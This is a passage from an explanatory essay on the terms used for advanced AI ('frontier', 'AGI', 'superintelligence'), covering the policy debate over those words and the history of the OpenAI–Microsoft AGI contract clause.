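| Frontier AI | Picks out the few most advanced models of the moment | Omits models behind them that may still be dangerous |
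| Advanced AI | Neutral and free of jargon | The speaker has to define "advanced" |
| General-purpose AI | Sounds less speculative than "AGI" | Covers GPT-4 as well as far stronger systems |
| AGI | Some developers are explicitly aiming for it | Sounds like science fiction or marketing, and may encourage a race |
| Transformative AI | Creates little hype | Jargon that experts understand differently |
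| Superintelligence | Stresses systems much smarter than people | Sounds like science fiction, and weaker systems could be very dangerous |

The post's author prefers "advanced AI" as a default and expects the last two terms to work worst. These judgements are based on experience, and some are now dated. Now that senators are introducing bills against superintelligence, the word probably sounds less like science fiction than it did in 2023. The objection that weaker systems could be very dangerous still holds, and it is the relevant one for intermediate systems.

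A specialist quoted in the post sometimes uses "high-risk systems" to distinguish AI by the danger it poses, which comes closest to a label for intermediate systems, but is wary of any language that suggests a clear threshold at which AI suddenly becomes catastrophic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called "AGI" confusing because it stresses generality above everything else, while his colleagues wanted human-level competence. He said GPT-3 was already general, but they weren't comfortable calling it AGI. Toner later criticized the term in a similar way.

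### The argument over "frontier"

Gina Helfrich, who works on AI ethics, argues that people should reject the term "frontier AI", partly because of the word's colonial associations. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), on Schneier on Security, similarly argues that people used the idea of open territory to justify land grabs and exploitation throughout American history, and that AI companies could use the frontier metaphor in the same way.

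People who keep the word "frontier" have practical reasons. According to the Forum post, it seems to be popular in Washington, at least among Democrats, who remember President Kennedy's "New Frontier". Companies use it too, so a campaigner who adopts it may seem friendlier to industry, which could help or hurt depending on the audience. The word also identifies a small group of models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants "frontier AI" laws to stay focused on models with exceptional risks because other laws already cover discrimination and surveillance. That partly answers the worry about present harms, but only where those other laws exist and regulators enforce them.

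Both sides think "frontier" makes people feel positive about exploration, but they disagree about whether this is harmful. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers support weaker rules for a "frontier model" than for a "highly capable foundation model", an alternative the post suggests. Until someone does, the metaphor is a fair reason to dislike the word but weak evidence that the word has changed policy.

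### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A label has much clearer consequences when a contract depends on it. For years, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That definition is clear enough to describe a goal, but two companies could dispute the meaning of "most" for years.

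In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI the year before. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but the companies could still disagree about whether a system is able to earn money it hasn't yet earned.

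The profit test, like Suleyman's $1 million challenge, was a poor measure of danger. The million professionals (D) could pass it by making $100,000 in profit each, while the biological design model (C) might never pass.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* adds that the two companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before then, it would have to stay within limits on computing power.

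Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that their contractual definition of AGI hadn't changed, but two months later they announced new terms. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. They are probably right. Jensen Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, but Microsoft's rights don't seem to have depended on whether he was correct.

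The companies first replaced a vague description of AGI with a sum of money, then added referees, and finally seem to have settled for dates. The difficulty of defining AGI could plausibly explain these changes, but so could other commercial interests, because the companies were renegotiating their whole relationship.

The contract is strong evidence that a label can determine legal scope, and the three state laws on frontier models add to it. In each case, however, the definition matters far more than the word. If California called the same models "very large models" but kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, developers would have the same duties.

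The word a law defines can still affect how courts apply the definition in some cases. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court refused to apply a law on chemical weapons to a woman who had put irritating chemicals on a rival's door and car. The law's definition seemed to cover what she did, but the court relied partly on what people ordinarily mean by "chemical weapon". A judge might similarly hesitate to treat a spam filter as "Super Intelligence", even if Congress wrote a definition that included it.

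### Agreeing on a word

Governments have cooperated without agreeing on what a term means, as with "frontier" at Bletchley Park and "Super Intelligence" in the talks between the United States and China.

It is much harder to show that the ambiguity made an agreement possible. Washington and Beijing might have held the same talks under a plainer name, and OpenAI and Microsoft may have had private definitions that satisfied both from the start. The claim is plausible but largely untested. Testing it would require drafts or accounts from negotiators showing that a clearer term would have ended the talks.

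A vague term can be useful, and diplomats sometimes choose one deliberately so that work can begin on what both sides accept. The risk is that they won't discover their disagreement until they have to decide whether the term covers a particular system. Negotiators could find out sooner if each side wrote down, before signing, whether the term covers an AI that designs pathogens but can't hold a conversation, or a million AI workers in a data centre, each about as capable as an ordinary office worker.
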